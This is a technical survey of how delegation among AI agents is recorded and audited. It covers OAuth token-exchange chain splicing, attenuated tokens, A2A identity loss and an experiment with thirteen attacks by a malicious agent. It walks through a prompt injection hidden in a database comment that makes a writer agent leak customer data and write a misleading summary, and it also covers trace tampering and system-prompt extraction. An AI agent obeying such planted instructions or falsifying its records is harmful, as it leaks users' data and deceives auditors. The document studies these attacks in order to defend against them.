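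| Attacker | Keys held | Issuer signs every hop | Accepting agent signs | Both parties sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | none | nothing further | nothing further | nothing further |
| One compromised agent | that agent's key, if it has one | can submit false hops to an issuer that doesn't check the sender | can replace its own record, drop later ones and claim any visible parent | can't claim a parent at another operator without its co-signature |
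| Issuer, or a thief with its key | issuer's key | can rewrite the authorization and every hop | can invent an authorization, but not the agents' records | can invent an authorization, but not the agents' records |
| Operator of several agents | keys of all its agents | can submit false hops for all its agents | can rewrite its records after the last one by another operator | can rewrite handovers among its own agents |
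| Two operators working together | keys at both ends of a handover | can submit matching false hops | can invent a handover between them | can invent a handover between them |
| Stranger on an open list | keys the stranger registered | gains nothing, because agents' keys play no role | can invent agents and attach them to any visible record | can invent agents and handovers among them |

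## Delegation histories inside access tokens

An OAuth access token can include a delegation history. The issuing server signs the whole token, but the agents named in the history sign nothing.

In OAuth, an authorization server issues access tokens, and services such as the mail server accept them. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an IETF standard from January 2020, defines how a program swaps one token for another. To record a delegation, the program sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies the person who is delegating, and the actor token identifies who will act for them. The server checks both and issues a new token that combines them.

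### The act claim in Alice's token

A claim is a named field in a token. If the agents exchange tokens at every handover of Alice's task, the mail agent ends up with a token like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "writer",
      "act": {
        "sub": "data-agent",
        "act": { "sub": "planner" }
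      }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies Alice, and `act` (for "actor") identifies the agent now acting for her. Each nested `act` identifies the previous agent, so the history runs from the mail agent back to the planner.

The authorization server signs the whole token, so nobody else can delete the data agent from the history without invalidating the signature. Each exchange produces a new token with a new signature. If the subject token already contains a history, the authorization server copies it into the new token. As in HDP 0.1, the history is the authorization server's statement about the agents. The mail server never sees the earlier tokens, so it can't check whether the writer passed the task on.

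Under the standard, the mail server may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to send the email. Earlier actors are "informational only".

### Splicing two tasks together

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya described to the IETF's OAuth mailing list how a dishonest agent can get an honest authorization server to sign a false history. The write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, calls this chain splicing. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from the language models Claude and Gemini, and reports no test on a running server.

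Suppose Bob's task goes through an export agent, the only agent that the mail server allows to send files outside the company. An attacker controls the writer in Alice's task and needs two things:

- a token for Alice's task, which the writer already has
- a credential that identifies the export agent

The writer might find the second token in a log or in storage that several agents share. If the export agent cooperates, it can log in to the authorization server as itself and give the writer the resulting token.

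The writer then submits its own token as the subject token and the export agent's credential as the actor token. Both are genuine, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same task. The server issues and signs this token:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "export-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "writer",
      "act": {
        "sub": "data-agent",
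        "act": { "sub": "planner" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This token records that Alice's task reached the export agent through the writer. If the writer stole the credential, the export agent had nothing to do with Alice's task. The history is closer to the truth if the export agent cooperated, because the writer did pass the task on and only lacked permission to do so. Chhaya treats both cases as histories that never happened.

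Chhaya anticipates the objection that earlier actors are only informational, and answers that companies use the history in audits anyway. The write-up even lists such use as a condition for the attack, but the attack in the example doesn't need it. The false link there connects Alice with the current actor, and under the standard, services are supposed to rely on both. The mail server receives a request on Alice's behalf from an agent that is allowed to send files outside, and sends the customer list without reading the inner history.

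### A flaw in the standard or a decision for the server

Comparing the two tokens would stop this splice. In the follow-up discussion, Chhaya (2026) proposed that the server should allow an exchange only if the subject token's `aud` (audience) claim, which identifies its intended recipient, matches the agent in the actor token. If the writer's token has the mail agent as its audience, the export agent's credential doesn't match, and the server refuses the exchange.

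The rule works only if `aud` contains a single name, but the claim is optional and can also hold a list. Because `aud` normally names the service that will accept the token, the writer would also need separate tokens for passing the task on and for calling a tool.

Chhaya found that the writer can get around the check by first asking the server for a token whose audience is the export agent. If the server issues the token without checking whether the writer may pass Alice's task to that agent, the splice succeeds on the next request. Another optional claim, `may_act`, lists who may act for the subject, and Ayesha Dissanayaka (2026) asked whether the server needs both checks. Chhaya thought it does, because a server that checked only `may_act` would still accept a listed agent's credential that the writer had copied from an unrelated task.

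Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft about agents acting for users, called the missing link between the tokens a structural blind spot. But she objected to listing every permitted agent in advance, because it often becomes clear only during the task which agents a planner needs. She suggested an extra step for the server to check each new handover, asking the user if necessary.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services disagreed that the standard needed more mandatory rules. He argued that each authorization server has to make its own risk decision about whether to accept an exchange, and that no single rule fits them all. He supported adding guidance to the standard's security section, but thought that a standard way to record chains of actors belonged in a separate draft. He also rejected Chhaya's precedent, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID, because its causes were an unsigned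 token and a missing check on which customer the token belonged to. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first claimed.

By March, Chhaya was asking only that the specifications name the attacks, arguing that no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains because nobody has told implementers to do so. Chhaya bases that claim on personal knowledge, not a survey. The request with the export agent as audience supports Lombardo's point, since only the company's own rules can determine whether the writer may involve that agent. Still, a server's developers can't apply such rules if they don't know the server has to make the decision. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an individual draft from June, also find that the standard lacks common rules for validating a delegation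 path.

### Signed records from the authorization server

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps `act` and adds a second claim, `delegation_chain`. It contains one record per handover between agents, newest first. Each record names the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and may include the permissions. The authorization server must sign every record. The delegating agent should sign it too, but a company may omit that signature. The proposal is the first version of an individual Internet-Draft by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. It dates from June 2026 and expires on 8 December.

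An agent can't remove or reorder records because the server signs the whole token. The signatures on each record don't cover the earlier records. The draft adds that with both signatures on each record, a compromised server can't forge delegations. Such a server can't invent a handover that the delegating agent never signed, but it could reuse a signed record for a different user, because the signed fields don't include the user. If the data agent passed work to the writer for both Alice and Bob, the server could put Bob's record, with the data agent's genuine signature, into Alice's chain, as long as the times and permissions fit. The draft has a field that refers to the user's original authorization, which would expose the swap, but it doesn't require that field in every record.

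Authority must stay the same or shrink at each hop, and the mail server has to check this. It can't do so if the records omit the permissions, because it normally receives only the last token. It then has to trust that the authorization server compared the permissions.

The mail server can check the signatures offline with the right public keys, but agents must contact the authorization server for every handover. Unless tokens expire within minutes, the mail server must also ask the authorization server about revoked delegations or receive notifications from it. Another rule invalidates the whole chain if any agent's key has expired, so an auditor who applied it a year later would reject many genuine histories.

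For tasks that cross company boundaries, Liu and colleagues build on the IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), which repeats the same exchange at each boundary. Their draft gives two incompatible rules for the signatures. In one passage, the mail server checks each record with the key of the authorization server that issued it. In another, the second company's server signs the first company's records again, so the mail server can check every record with that server's key. Under the second rule, the second company could rewrite any of the first company's records that the delegating agents didn't sign.

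### Tokens whose authority can only shrink

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes handovers that do not involve the authorization server. It is the second version of an individual Internet-Draft, dated September 2026 and expiring on 7 March 2027. The draft is aimed at WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identities for programs that span several systems. Asor works at Attenu and offers a software library that implements the draft.

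Each handover creates a new token that contains the SHA-256 hash of its parent, and the last agent presents all the tokens together. If Aᵢ stands for the authority in token i, the verifier requires

Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₀.

Attenuation is the usual term for narrowing authority in this way. A token's authority consists of scopes, which are named operations, and constraints such as a maximum number of rows. A child token may use only scopes that its parent covers. It must repeat every constraint, either unchanged or stricter, and may not expire later. Alice's task could look like this:

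| Token | Holder | Scopes | Allowed recipients | Maximum rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | planner | `sales.*`, `mail.send` | Alice's team | 5,000 |
| 1 | data agent | `sales.read`, `mail.send` | Alice's team | 500 |
| 2 | writer | `mail.send` | Alice's team | 500 |
| 3 | mail agent | `mail.send` | Alice's team | 500 |

This would have prevented the leak to the outside address, because no agent can remove the list of recipients or add to it. A writer that passes the task to the export agent therefore can't give it permission to send the report elsewhere.

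The table also shows a drawback of shrinking authority in a straight chain. The mail agent needs `mail.send`, so the data agent and the writer must have it too, although neither sends email. A hidden instruction in the database could then make the data agent send an email. The planner can avoid this by delegating to each agent directly, but then it must coordinate all their work.

The verifier's eight steps check the signatures, parent hashes, depth, authority, expiry times, the presenter's key, revocation and finally the requested action. All of them work offline if the verifier has a recent copy of the revocation list. The draft doesn't clearly specify which key must sign each token. A trusted root key must sign token 0, but the procedure requires only a valid signature on later tokens.

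The obvious rule would be for the parent token's holder to sign the child token, since every token already names its holder's key. Without such a rule, someone who saw the planner's token could compute its hash, create a child token for themselves and sign it with their own key. The check on the presenter's key wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the last token. A careful implementer would probably prevent it, but two implementers might do so differently.

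### Narrowing in the Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) takes a similar approach but uses the Biscuit format for tasks with several hops. Each delegation adds a block that names both agents, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the handover. The verifier evaluates all the blocks together and rejects the token if any block would widen the permissions an earlier one allowed. It does this locally, though it may first have to download the issuer's public key.

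Prakash writes that every agent signs its block with its own key, but in the worked example the tool fetches only the issuer's key and then checks all the signatures. Although Biscuit allows this, anyone who holds the open token can sign its next block, so the signature doesn't prove that the named agent made it. To prove that, the verifier would also have to look up the agent's own key and check a signature made with it.

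Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed delegations beyond the depth limit and delegations without a stated reason. Both break rules that AIP introduces, so the comparison favours AIP. Prakash did not test splicing two chains. In a run with two language model agents, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749 milliseconds.

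Narrowing permissions at every hop doesn't limit the total that all the agents can use. Each AIP budget caps only a single token, so a planner that may spend one dollar can give ten agents a dollar each. Prakash leaves adding up the spending to the surrounding software. Asor's row limits have the same gap, since the format doesn't restrict how many child tokens a token can have.

The preprint and an individual Internet-Draft both date from March 2026. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) cites the Internet-Draft, which would have expired in September unless Prakash renewed it, because such drafts last six months at most.

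| Design | Who signs a hop | Offline checking | Can authority only shrink? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | authorization server signs the whole token | yes, for the token's signature | server decides | IETF standard |
| Liu and colleagues | authorization server, ideally also the delegating agent | signatures yes, revocation often not | yes, but verifiers may have to trust the server | individual draft, Alibaba, Cisco and Okta |
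| Asor | unclear after the first token | yes, with a recent revocation list | yes, the verifier checks each step | individual draft, Attenu |
| Prakash | each agent, though the example doesn't check agents' own keys | yes, with the issuer's public key | yes, the verifier checks all blocks | preprint and individual draft, Indian School of Business |

### How Agent2Agent loses Alice's identity

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents find each other and pass on tasks, including between companies. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that A2A's core rules don't carry the original user's identity from one hop to the next. Each agent authenticates only its immediate caller, so the mail agent knows that the writer sent the task but not that Alice requested it.

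The loss matters when an agent needs another credential during a task. Suppose the mail agent asks for access to the mail server. Its request passes back through the writer, the data agent and the planner to Alice, but nothing in it identifies the mail agent, so it seems to come from the planner. If Alice obtains the credential and sends it back the same way, a compromised writer can keep a copy and use it later.

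Lotfi and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions. They found eleven weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without breaking any rule, even if every optional safeguard is switched on. Expert reviewers accepted about 73% of the reported weaknesses, which fits eleven out of fifteen. For the identity loss, a model checker found a sequence of steps leading to it, and found none after they added a verifiable delegation history. They haven't yet reproduced the attacks in running agents. They reported the identity loss to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

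One proposal is for every task to carry a signed token containing the originator and the delegation chain, which OAuth Token Exchange could produce. The mail agent would then learn of Alice's role from the token. But with plain Token Exchange the chain could still be spliced, so the authorization server would also have to check each handover.

### Fifteen attacks on a reimbursement claim

Donno and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested what verification can add to A2A without changing the core protocol. In their simulated workflow, a client asks a patient agent for a medical reimbursement. The request then passes to a hospital agent and on to an insurance agent. They added three layers of protection one after another:

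| Configuration | Median local processing time | Size of data |
|---|---|---|
| A2A alone | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| plus signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| plus evidence of the original authorization | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| plus a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The times exclude network latency. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including changed amounts, an unauthorized hop, a false sender and replays. In the attack it accepted, the attacker added the right to approve reimbursements to the hospital agent's permissions. The verifier's delegation-path check compares the names and order of the agents but not their permissions, so it did not detect the change. That test ran only this check. In the complete system, an outsider would also have needed the key that protects the evidence.

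In a separate experiment, the hospital agent had the key for the HMAC that protects the evidence. In the prototype, all agents that create or check the evidence share this key. The hospital agent raised the authorized amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the HMAC and signed the request with its own key. The request passed every check, and the insurance agent accepted it.

Signing the original authorization with a key that the hospital agent doesn't have would prevent this change. The insurance agent could then read the 120-euro limit in the signed original and reject any later hop that exceeds it.

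## Finding the agent responsible

Alice learns that her sales report, with customers' names in it, went to an outside address. She forwards the completed trace, five messages in the format of Laws and colleagues, to an auditor who has to find out which of the four agents caused the leak. If a signature, a hash or one of the protocol's rules is broken, the auditor can narrow the suspects from that alone. If none of these is broken, the auditor gives the messages to a language model and asks it which agent is malicious.

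### From a complaint to a list of suspects

The auditor starts with six checks:

1. Alice's signature on m₀ and every agent's signature on its own message must be valid.
2. Each message must contain the correct hash of the message before it.
3. The task identifier, the deadline and the list of allowed agents must match m₀ throughout, and every agent that took part must be on the list.
4. The receiver named in each message must be the sender of the next, and the step numbers must run from 0 without a gap.
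5. The timestamps must not run backwards, apart from a small tolerance for inaccurate clocks, and every step must finish before the deadline.
6. The last message must go to Alice and contain the result.

If a check fails, the auditor draws up a blame set of every agent that could be responsible. A violation inside a signed message leaves only one suspect. Suppose the writer adds the export agent to the list of allowed agents in m₃ and signs the message. Check 3 fails, and only the writer's key could have produced the signature. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) describes the same principle for computer networks, where the signature on an invalid log entry is evidence that anyone can pass on and that the signer cannot deny. Two signed messages for the same step reveal a fork and also incriminate a single agent. All such evidence identifies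 a key, so it points to the wrong party if somebody has stolen the key.

### Why a broken signature leaves two suspects

Suppose the mail agent rejects m₃ and shows the auditor a copy with an invalid signature. The auditor can't tell whether the writer or the mail agent damaged the message, because the bytes are the same in both cases. Asking the writer for its own copy doesn't help, because the writer can produce a correctly signed m₃ whether or not it ever sent one.

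The blame set therefore contains both agents. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of them is malicious. If both were honest, the writer's signature would be valid and the message would arrive unchanged, so the mail agent would have no reason to reject it. The proof assumes that the network never damages a message, so an accidental change of encoding could put two honest agents in the blame set.

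Blaming the connection between two parties is an older idea from wireless networks. *ODSBR* (Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues, 2008) adopted it because tracing a fault to a single device is resource-intensive and, if most devices are malicious, provably impossible. Repeated incidents can still reveal the culprit. If the writer shares one blame set with the mail agent, another with the data agent and a third with the archive agent, and those three have no other incidents, the writer is the likely cause. The protocol has no reputation system, so somebody would have to keep track of these incidents separately.

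Limiting the suspects to two also depends on how thoroughly the agents check. Under sender verification, the mail agent wouldn't notice if the writer altered the planner's message m₁. The auditor would later find an invalid signature on m₁, even though its sender, the planner, and its recipient, the data agent, are both innocent. The proof doesn't cover this case. The data agent, the writer and the mail agent all handled m₁ after the planner signed it, so any of them could have altered it. If every agent had verified the whole trace, the mail agent would have rejected the trace on arrival, leaving only itself and the writer as suspects.

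*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way to avoid the two-suspect problem in networks of computers. Each receiver returns a signed acknowledgement, so both sides have evidence of the handover. If no acknowledgement arrives, the sender gives the message to the receiver's witnesses, a group of other computers which check the signature and forward the message. The receiver can no longer claim that the signature was invalid. This adds traffic, which grows with the square of the number of computers if the system has to detect every violation.

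### A task that never comes back

If a task misses its deadline, the blame set contains the sender and receiver of the last message in the longest valid trace that the auditor can collect. Suppose this trace ends with m₂, in which the data agent hands over to the writer. As before, the proof that at least one of them is malicious starts by assuming that both are honest. Let D be the deadline and ε an upper limit on delivery time and clock differences combined.

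1. The data agent hands over the task only if the writer still has time to send its own message before D − ε.
2. The writer receives m₂, because messages between honest agents always arrive.
3. The writer's software has a timeout that makes it send its next message before D − ε.
4. If that message goes to another agent, the writer has a longer trace and would give it to the auditor. If it contains the result for Alice, it reaches her before D. Either outcome contradicts what happened.

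Honest agents may find these conditions hard to meet. The data agent has to estimate how long the writer will need. If the writer's language model hangs, the writer's software must interrupt the model and send at least a partial result, or the auditor will suspect an honest writer.

The argument also holds only if users are honest. If Alice received her report but denied receiving it, the longest trace would end with m₄, which the mail agent sent to her. Since the protocol treats Alice as honest, the mail agent would be the only suspect. A customer who didn't want to pay for a finished task could exploit this.

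Haeberlen and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from silence because they set no time limit on delivery. In their system, a computer that ignores a message is "suspected" and can clear itself by answering later. It is "exposed" only if there is proof that it broke the rules.

### When every signature is valid

Alice's trace may well pass all six checks. The writer could have attached the customer list, named an outside address in its instructions to the mail agent and signed a valid m₃. The auditor then has to judge the content of the messages.

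Haeberlen and colleagues automated this step by replaying each computer's log through a reference copy of its software and comparing the outputs. This works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, and agents built on language models often don't. Laws and colleagues use another language model as the judge. The auditor's software turns the trace into plain text with four entries for each step: the task the agent received, the part it did itself, its result and the work it passed on. The software leaves out the signatures and hashes, which it has already checked, and adds a running count of hops and the total time.

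The prompt lists three things an attacker might want: a wrong answer, a slower or more expensive task, or confidential information from other agents. It adds that agents are expected to share facts about the task. The model outputs one name and a reason. The printed prompt states that exactly one agent is malicious and instructs the model to choose one even if none is obviously malicious, although Laws and colleagues describe the prompt as allowing for at most one malicious agent.

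### Thirteen attacks on AgentNet

Laws and colleagues first measured what a malicious agent can do without the protocol. They attacked AgentNet, a system that Yang, Chai and colleagues introduced in *AgentNet* (2025). It has no central coordinator, and each agent decides which part of a task to do itself and where to send the rest. Its code lets agents read their neighbours' memories, but Laws and colleagues turned this off because they consider memories confidential.

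The tasks came from HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions designed so that no agent can find the answer alone. In one task, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels and supplies. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these facts. Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) and tested 15 older models on it. The models were right 30.1% of the time in groups, but 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts.

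For the attacks, each team had four workers, which learned from 20 training tasks and then attempted 20 new ones, with five trials per new task. In each attack trial, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The agents ran on either gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, or Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, whose weights are public. Without an attacker, gpt-6.1-sol succeeded in 91 of the 100 trials and Qwen in 38.

The task reached the malicious agent in 63 to 74% of trials with gpt-6.1-sol and 42 to 66% with Qwen, depending on the attack. The table covers only these trials. For the five attacks on the answer, it also leaves out trials that the agents had got wrong without an attacker.

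| Attack | What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | returns a wrong answer to the user | 100% succeed | 100% succeed |
| Delegated falsification | tells another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% succeed | 91% succeed |
| Intermediate falsification | passes on a false partial result | 46% succeed | 86% succeed |
| Task rewriting | changes the user's request | 100% succeed | 100% succeed |
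| Trace tampering | changes, drops or adds entries in the list of completed work | 43% succeed | 56% succeed |
| Weakest-link delegation | always chooses the least capable agent | 2.7 times as long | 2.3 times as long |
| Livelock | keeps having the task sent back to itself | 2.4 times as long | 2.1 times as long |
| Context bloat | pads the request with long text | 7.7 times the input text | 1.5 times the input text |
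| Self-appointed coordinator | rewrites the request so that all work passes through it | 2.7 times as long | 3.2 times as long |
| Memory extraction | asks one agent for its stored tasks | 94% leaked | 55% leaked |
| Collective memory extraction | asks every agent for its stored tasks | 93% leaked | 55% leaked |
| Model fingerprinting | asks which model an agent uses | 66% leaked | 52% leaked |
| System prompt extraction | asks for an agent's basic instructions | 1% leaked | 33% leaked |

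The leakage figures measure how closely the text the attacker obtained matches the original. For memories, the original is the set of past tasks that the victim retrieved as relevant, not everything it had stored. The four attacks on time and cost also lowered gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 91% to between 74% and 84%.

Trace tampering is the attack closest to the edits that signed chains should expose. It succeeded in 43% of trials with gpt-6.1-sol (about 29 of 67) and 56% with Qwen (14 of 25). It succeeds less often than direct falsification because later agents can still reach the right answer from the remaining facts. The Qwen figure is hard to interpret because the model solved only 38 trials without an attacker, so some of the 25 would probably have failed on a second attempt even without an attack. Laws and colleagues don't correct for this.

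### What the signatures caught and what the model inferred

To test attribution, Laws and colleagues used the traces recorded with gpt-6.1-sol and had the same model act as auditor. They measured recall as the share of traces in which the blame set contains the malicious agent. Precision was scored with full credit if the malicious agent is the only one in the blame set, half credit if it is one of two, and none if it is missing. Averaged over the thirteen attacks, recall was 98% and precision 83%.

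These averages combine two kinds of detection. Task rewriting, trace tampering, context bloat and the self-appointed coordinator all change something that another party has signed. With full-trace verification, the next agent detects the change while the task is still running, without using a language model. Recall for these four attacks is 100%, but precision is 50%, because a broken signature always leaves two suspects.

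The language model judged the other nine attacks. It named the malicious agent in 97% of traces on average and took 3.3 seconds per audit. Because it always names exactly one agent, its recall and precision are the same, and whenever it misses the malicious agent it names an innocent one. It did worst on falsified intermediate results, where it named the wrong agent in 17% of traces.

The perfect score for the four attacks that signatures catch applies only if the attacker edits earlier messages. An agent that knew about the protocol could leave Alice's request unchanged and put a false version of it into the instructions it signs for the next agent. It could add the padding there as well. All signatures would then be valid, so detection would depend on the language model. The recorded attacks took place in a system without the protocol, so the attackers had no reason to adapt to it.

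Laws and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters. They adapted a generic prompt from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, for which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The best method in that paper, tested with older models, identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. The table compares the generic prompt with the tailored one and with a version that also describes all thirteen attacks.

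| Attack | Generic prompt | Tailored prompt | Tailored prompt with attack descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Intermediate falsification | 49% | 83% | 88% |
| Weakest-link delegation | 30% | 92% | 92% |
| Livelock | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory extraction | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Collective memory extraction | 78% | 100% | 100% |
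| Average | 64% | 96% | 97% |

The generic prompt is about whose mistake led to the wrong solution, which doesn't fit memory extraction because the agents usually still solved the task. The prompt's 14% accuracy is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four workers. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the trace given with the generic prompt also lacked the hop count and total time, which are useful clues when an agent keeps choosing weak partners.

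### False alarms and collusion

None of these figures measures how often the auditor would accuse an agent when there was no attack. Every trace that the language model judged came from an attack, and the prompt doesn't allow it to answer that nobody is malicious. Laws and colleagues justify this by having users call the auditor only when they suspect a problem. But users can also suspect a problem because an honest agent made a mistake or a server was slow. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints result from attacks. Even if the auditor identified all 20 attackers, it would also name 80 innocent agents, so only one accusation in five would be correct.

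Letting a language model answer "nobody" may not stop it from blaming an innocent agent. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) simulated 300 robot-factory accidents for which no one was to blame. Language models judging these accidents named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. These tests used Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model than gpt-6.1-sol, so newer models might do better. Du and Chen's system named no culprit in any of the 300 cases. It reruns an incident without the suspected message and checks whether the harm still occurs, which works reliably only if the whole system can be replayed exactly.

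The experiment also doesn't test collusion, since each trial had only one malicious agent. The two proofs about handovers still hold if agents collude, because they rule out only the case where both ends are honest. The language model, however, outputs only one name, so if the writer and the mail agent had planned the leak together, at least one would escape blame.

Colluding agents could also try to shift the blame onto an honest one. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which malicious insiders with valid keys made an innocent agent a cause of the harm, for example by giving a dangerous command only if the innocent agent had sent a certain message. Their system detected the innocent agent's involvement every time but never found it culpable, because the system finds an agent culpable only if that agent's own signed messages break a rule registered for it in advance.

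Du and Chen prove that if honest agents can make mistakes, no standard that relies only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. The language model did worst on falsified intermediate results, which are a likely example because a deliberate error and an honest one can leave the same record.

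## What a valid chain proves about authority and responsibility

Suppose that all four hops of Alice's HDP token verify and that nobody has stolen a key. An investigator of the leaked report still has four separate questions:

| Question | What the valid chain shows | What the investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the record? | which key signed each hop | evidence of who controlled that key |
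| Was the step authorized? | the request and limits that the issuer recorded for Alice | a judgment on whether the step fits the request |
| What did the agent do? | the summary that the agent submitted | server logs or the output itself |
| Who should answer for it? | which agents the issuer recorded as taking part | contracts, company rules and the law |

The chain answers the first question best, although in HDP 0.1 the key is always the issuer's. It answers the second only in part. Alice's token permits `database_read` and `mail_send`, so software can confirm that a query or an email uses a permitted tool. But a query for customers' names and addresses uses the same tool as a query for sales totals. Whether Alice wanted the names has to be judged from one sentence of plain English, and HDP leaves the application to compare the query with that sentence. Dalugoda suggests combining the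 token with separate software that enforces limits while the agents run.

Checking each task separately can also miss a harmful plan. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand over work, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that an attacker can split a forbidden goal into harmless-looking tasks. One task might export customers' names for a mailing, and another might send a file to a supplier. Each task would have its own valid chain, and only someone who compared the two would notice that the file contained the names.

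### A genuine record with a misleading summary

The third question is hardest to answer when an honest agent has followed a hidden instruction. Suppose an attacker, posing as a customer, has typed a comment into the sales database. It tells whoever prepares a report to attach the customer list, address it to an outside mailbox and record the step as formatting. The data agent returns the sales figures together with customers' names and comments. The writer's language model takes the comment for an instruction and follows it. The writer then submits this hop record:

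```
{
  "seq": 3,
  "agent_id": "writer",
  "agent_type": "sub-agent",
  "timestamp": 1791200120000,
  "action_summary": "Format the sales report for delivery.",
  "parent_hop": 2
}
```

The issuer signs the writer's record like any other hop. The record belongs in the chain because the writer received the task from the data agent and passed it on. Its number, parent, timestamp and signature are all correct, and no check compares its summary with the attached file. The mail agent adds an equally harmless summary about sending the report, and the finished token verifies.

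Dalugoda contrasts a misleading summary with a hidden instruction that makes an agent act without adding a hop. The missing hop leaves a gap that an auditor can look for. An attacker can produce a misleading summary by adding just one sentence to the hidden instruction, and the summary leaves no such gap.

The company could have the software around the language model record which tools the model called and which files it attached, instead of having the model write the summary. The software already has this information. The traces of Laws and colleagues also contain the draft itself, where an auditor would see the names.

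### Actions without a record

If the mail agent sends the email but never adds hop 4, the three-hop token is still valid, so the missing record can be detected only by comparing the chain with the action. The mail server can do this because it handles every email. It could refuse emails without a complete chain, or accept them and flag them for an audit, but HDP's October rules allow only flagging.

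To make flagging work, the mail server could store the token's identifier with each log entry. The auditor's software would then look for emails without a token and for emails whose token doesn't end with a hop by the mail agent. The second search would find Alice's email. Someone other than the mail agent's operator has to keep the server's log, or the operator could delete the entry as well.

Checking the chain catches only actions that pass through a participating service. If the mail agent can open a browser and log in to a webmail account, it can send a message without using the company's mail server. Agents can also influence each other without a handover, for instance if the writing agent leaves a note in a shared folder and the mail agent later reads it. The company has to close such routes with ordinary access controls.

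Refusing requests that lack a chain is also impractical while few agents produce chains. A mail server that did so today would block almost all legitimate email from agents.

### Connecting the record to the released file

Liu and Yu narrow the gap between record and action by including a hash of each output in the signed record. The operator's runtime, the software that hosts the agent, takes three steps before it releases the writer's file:

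1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the file's exact bytes.
2. It puts the hash into a record with the operator's name, the creation and expiry times, a reference to the parent record and a nonce.
3. It signs the entire record with the operator's key.

The language model doesn't hold the key or fill in the signed fields. A hidden instruction can therefore make the writer produce a harmful file, but it can't make the writer record a different file's hash.

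Suppose a contractor runs the writer and Alice obtains a copy of the leaked file. She computes its hash and compares it with the one in the writer's record. If they match and the signature is valid, the contractor's runtime signed a record of this exact file, even if the summary describes it differently. The hashes won't match if even one byte has changed, for example because the recipient opened and resaved the file, so Alice would then need an unaltered copy.

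The result depends on the contractor's runtime being honest, which Liu and Yu state as an assumption. A dishonest contractor could release the customer list and sign the hash of a clean report. The signature would be valid and the leaked file would match no record, so the contractor could deny having released it. If the next agent belongs to another company, that company can hash what it receives and reject anything that doesn't match the signed hash, but an outsider who wants the customer list has no reason to do so.

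The contractor could also release a second file without recording it. Liu and Yu's prototype doesn't number the outputs within a session, so a verifier can't see that one is missing. The prototype also shows only who released a file. If an attacker directed the writer's work, the runtime still signs the result.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend running sensitive tasks in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. The contractor could then no longer replace the runtime unnoticed. Alice's company would have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead, and somebody would still have to check the code for mistakes.

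### How a chain helps to settle a dispute

Without a delegation record, the investigation could start with the wrong person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how agents often impersonate users, for example by operating a browser in their name, so outside services can't tell the agent from the user. The mail server's log would then show Alice sending the customer list herself. A token that names both the user and the agent prevents this confusion.

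*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent has the permissions it needs, and which user the agent acts for. A mail server's operator, for example, would then know whom to contact about a suspicious email. Dalugoda adds that a company that can't connect an agent's action to a particular human authorization faces growing legal risk as AI regulation develops.

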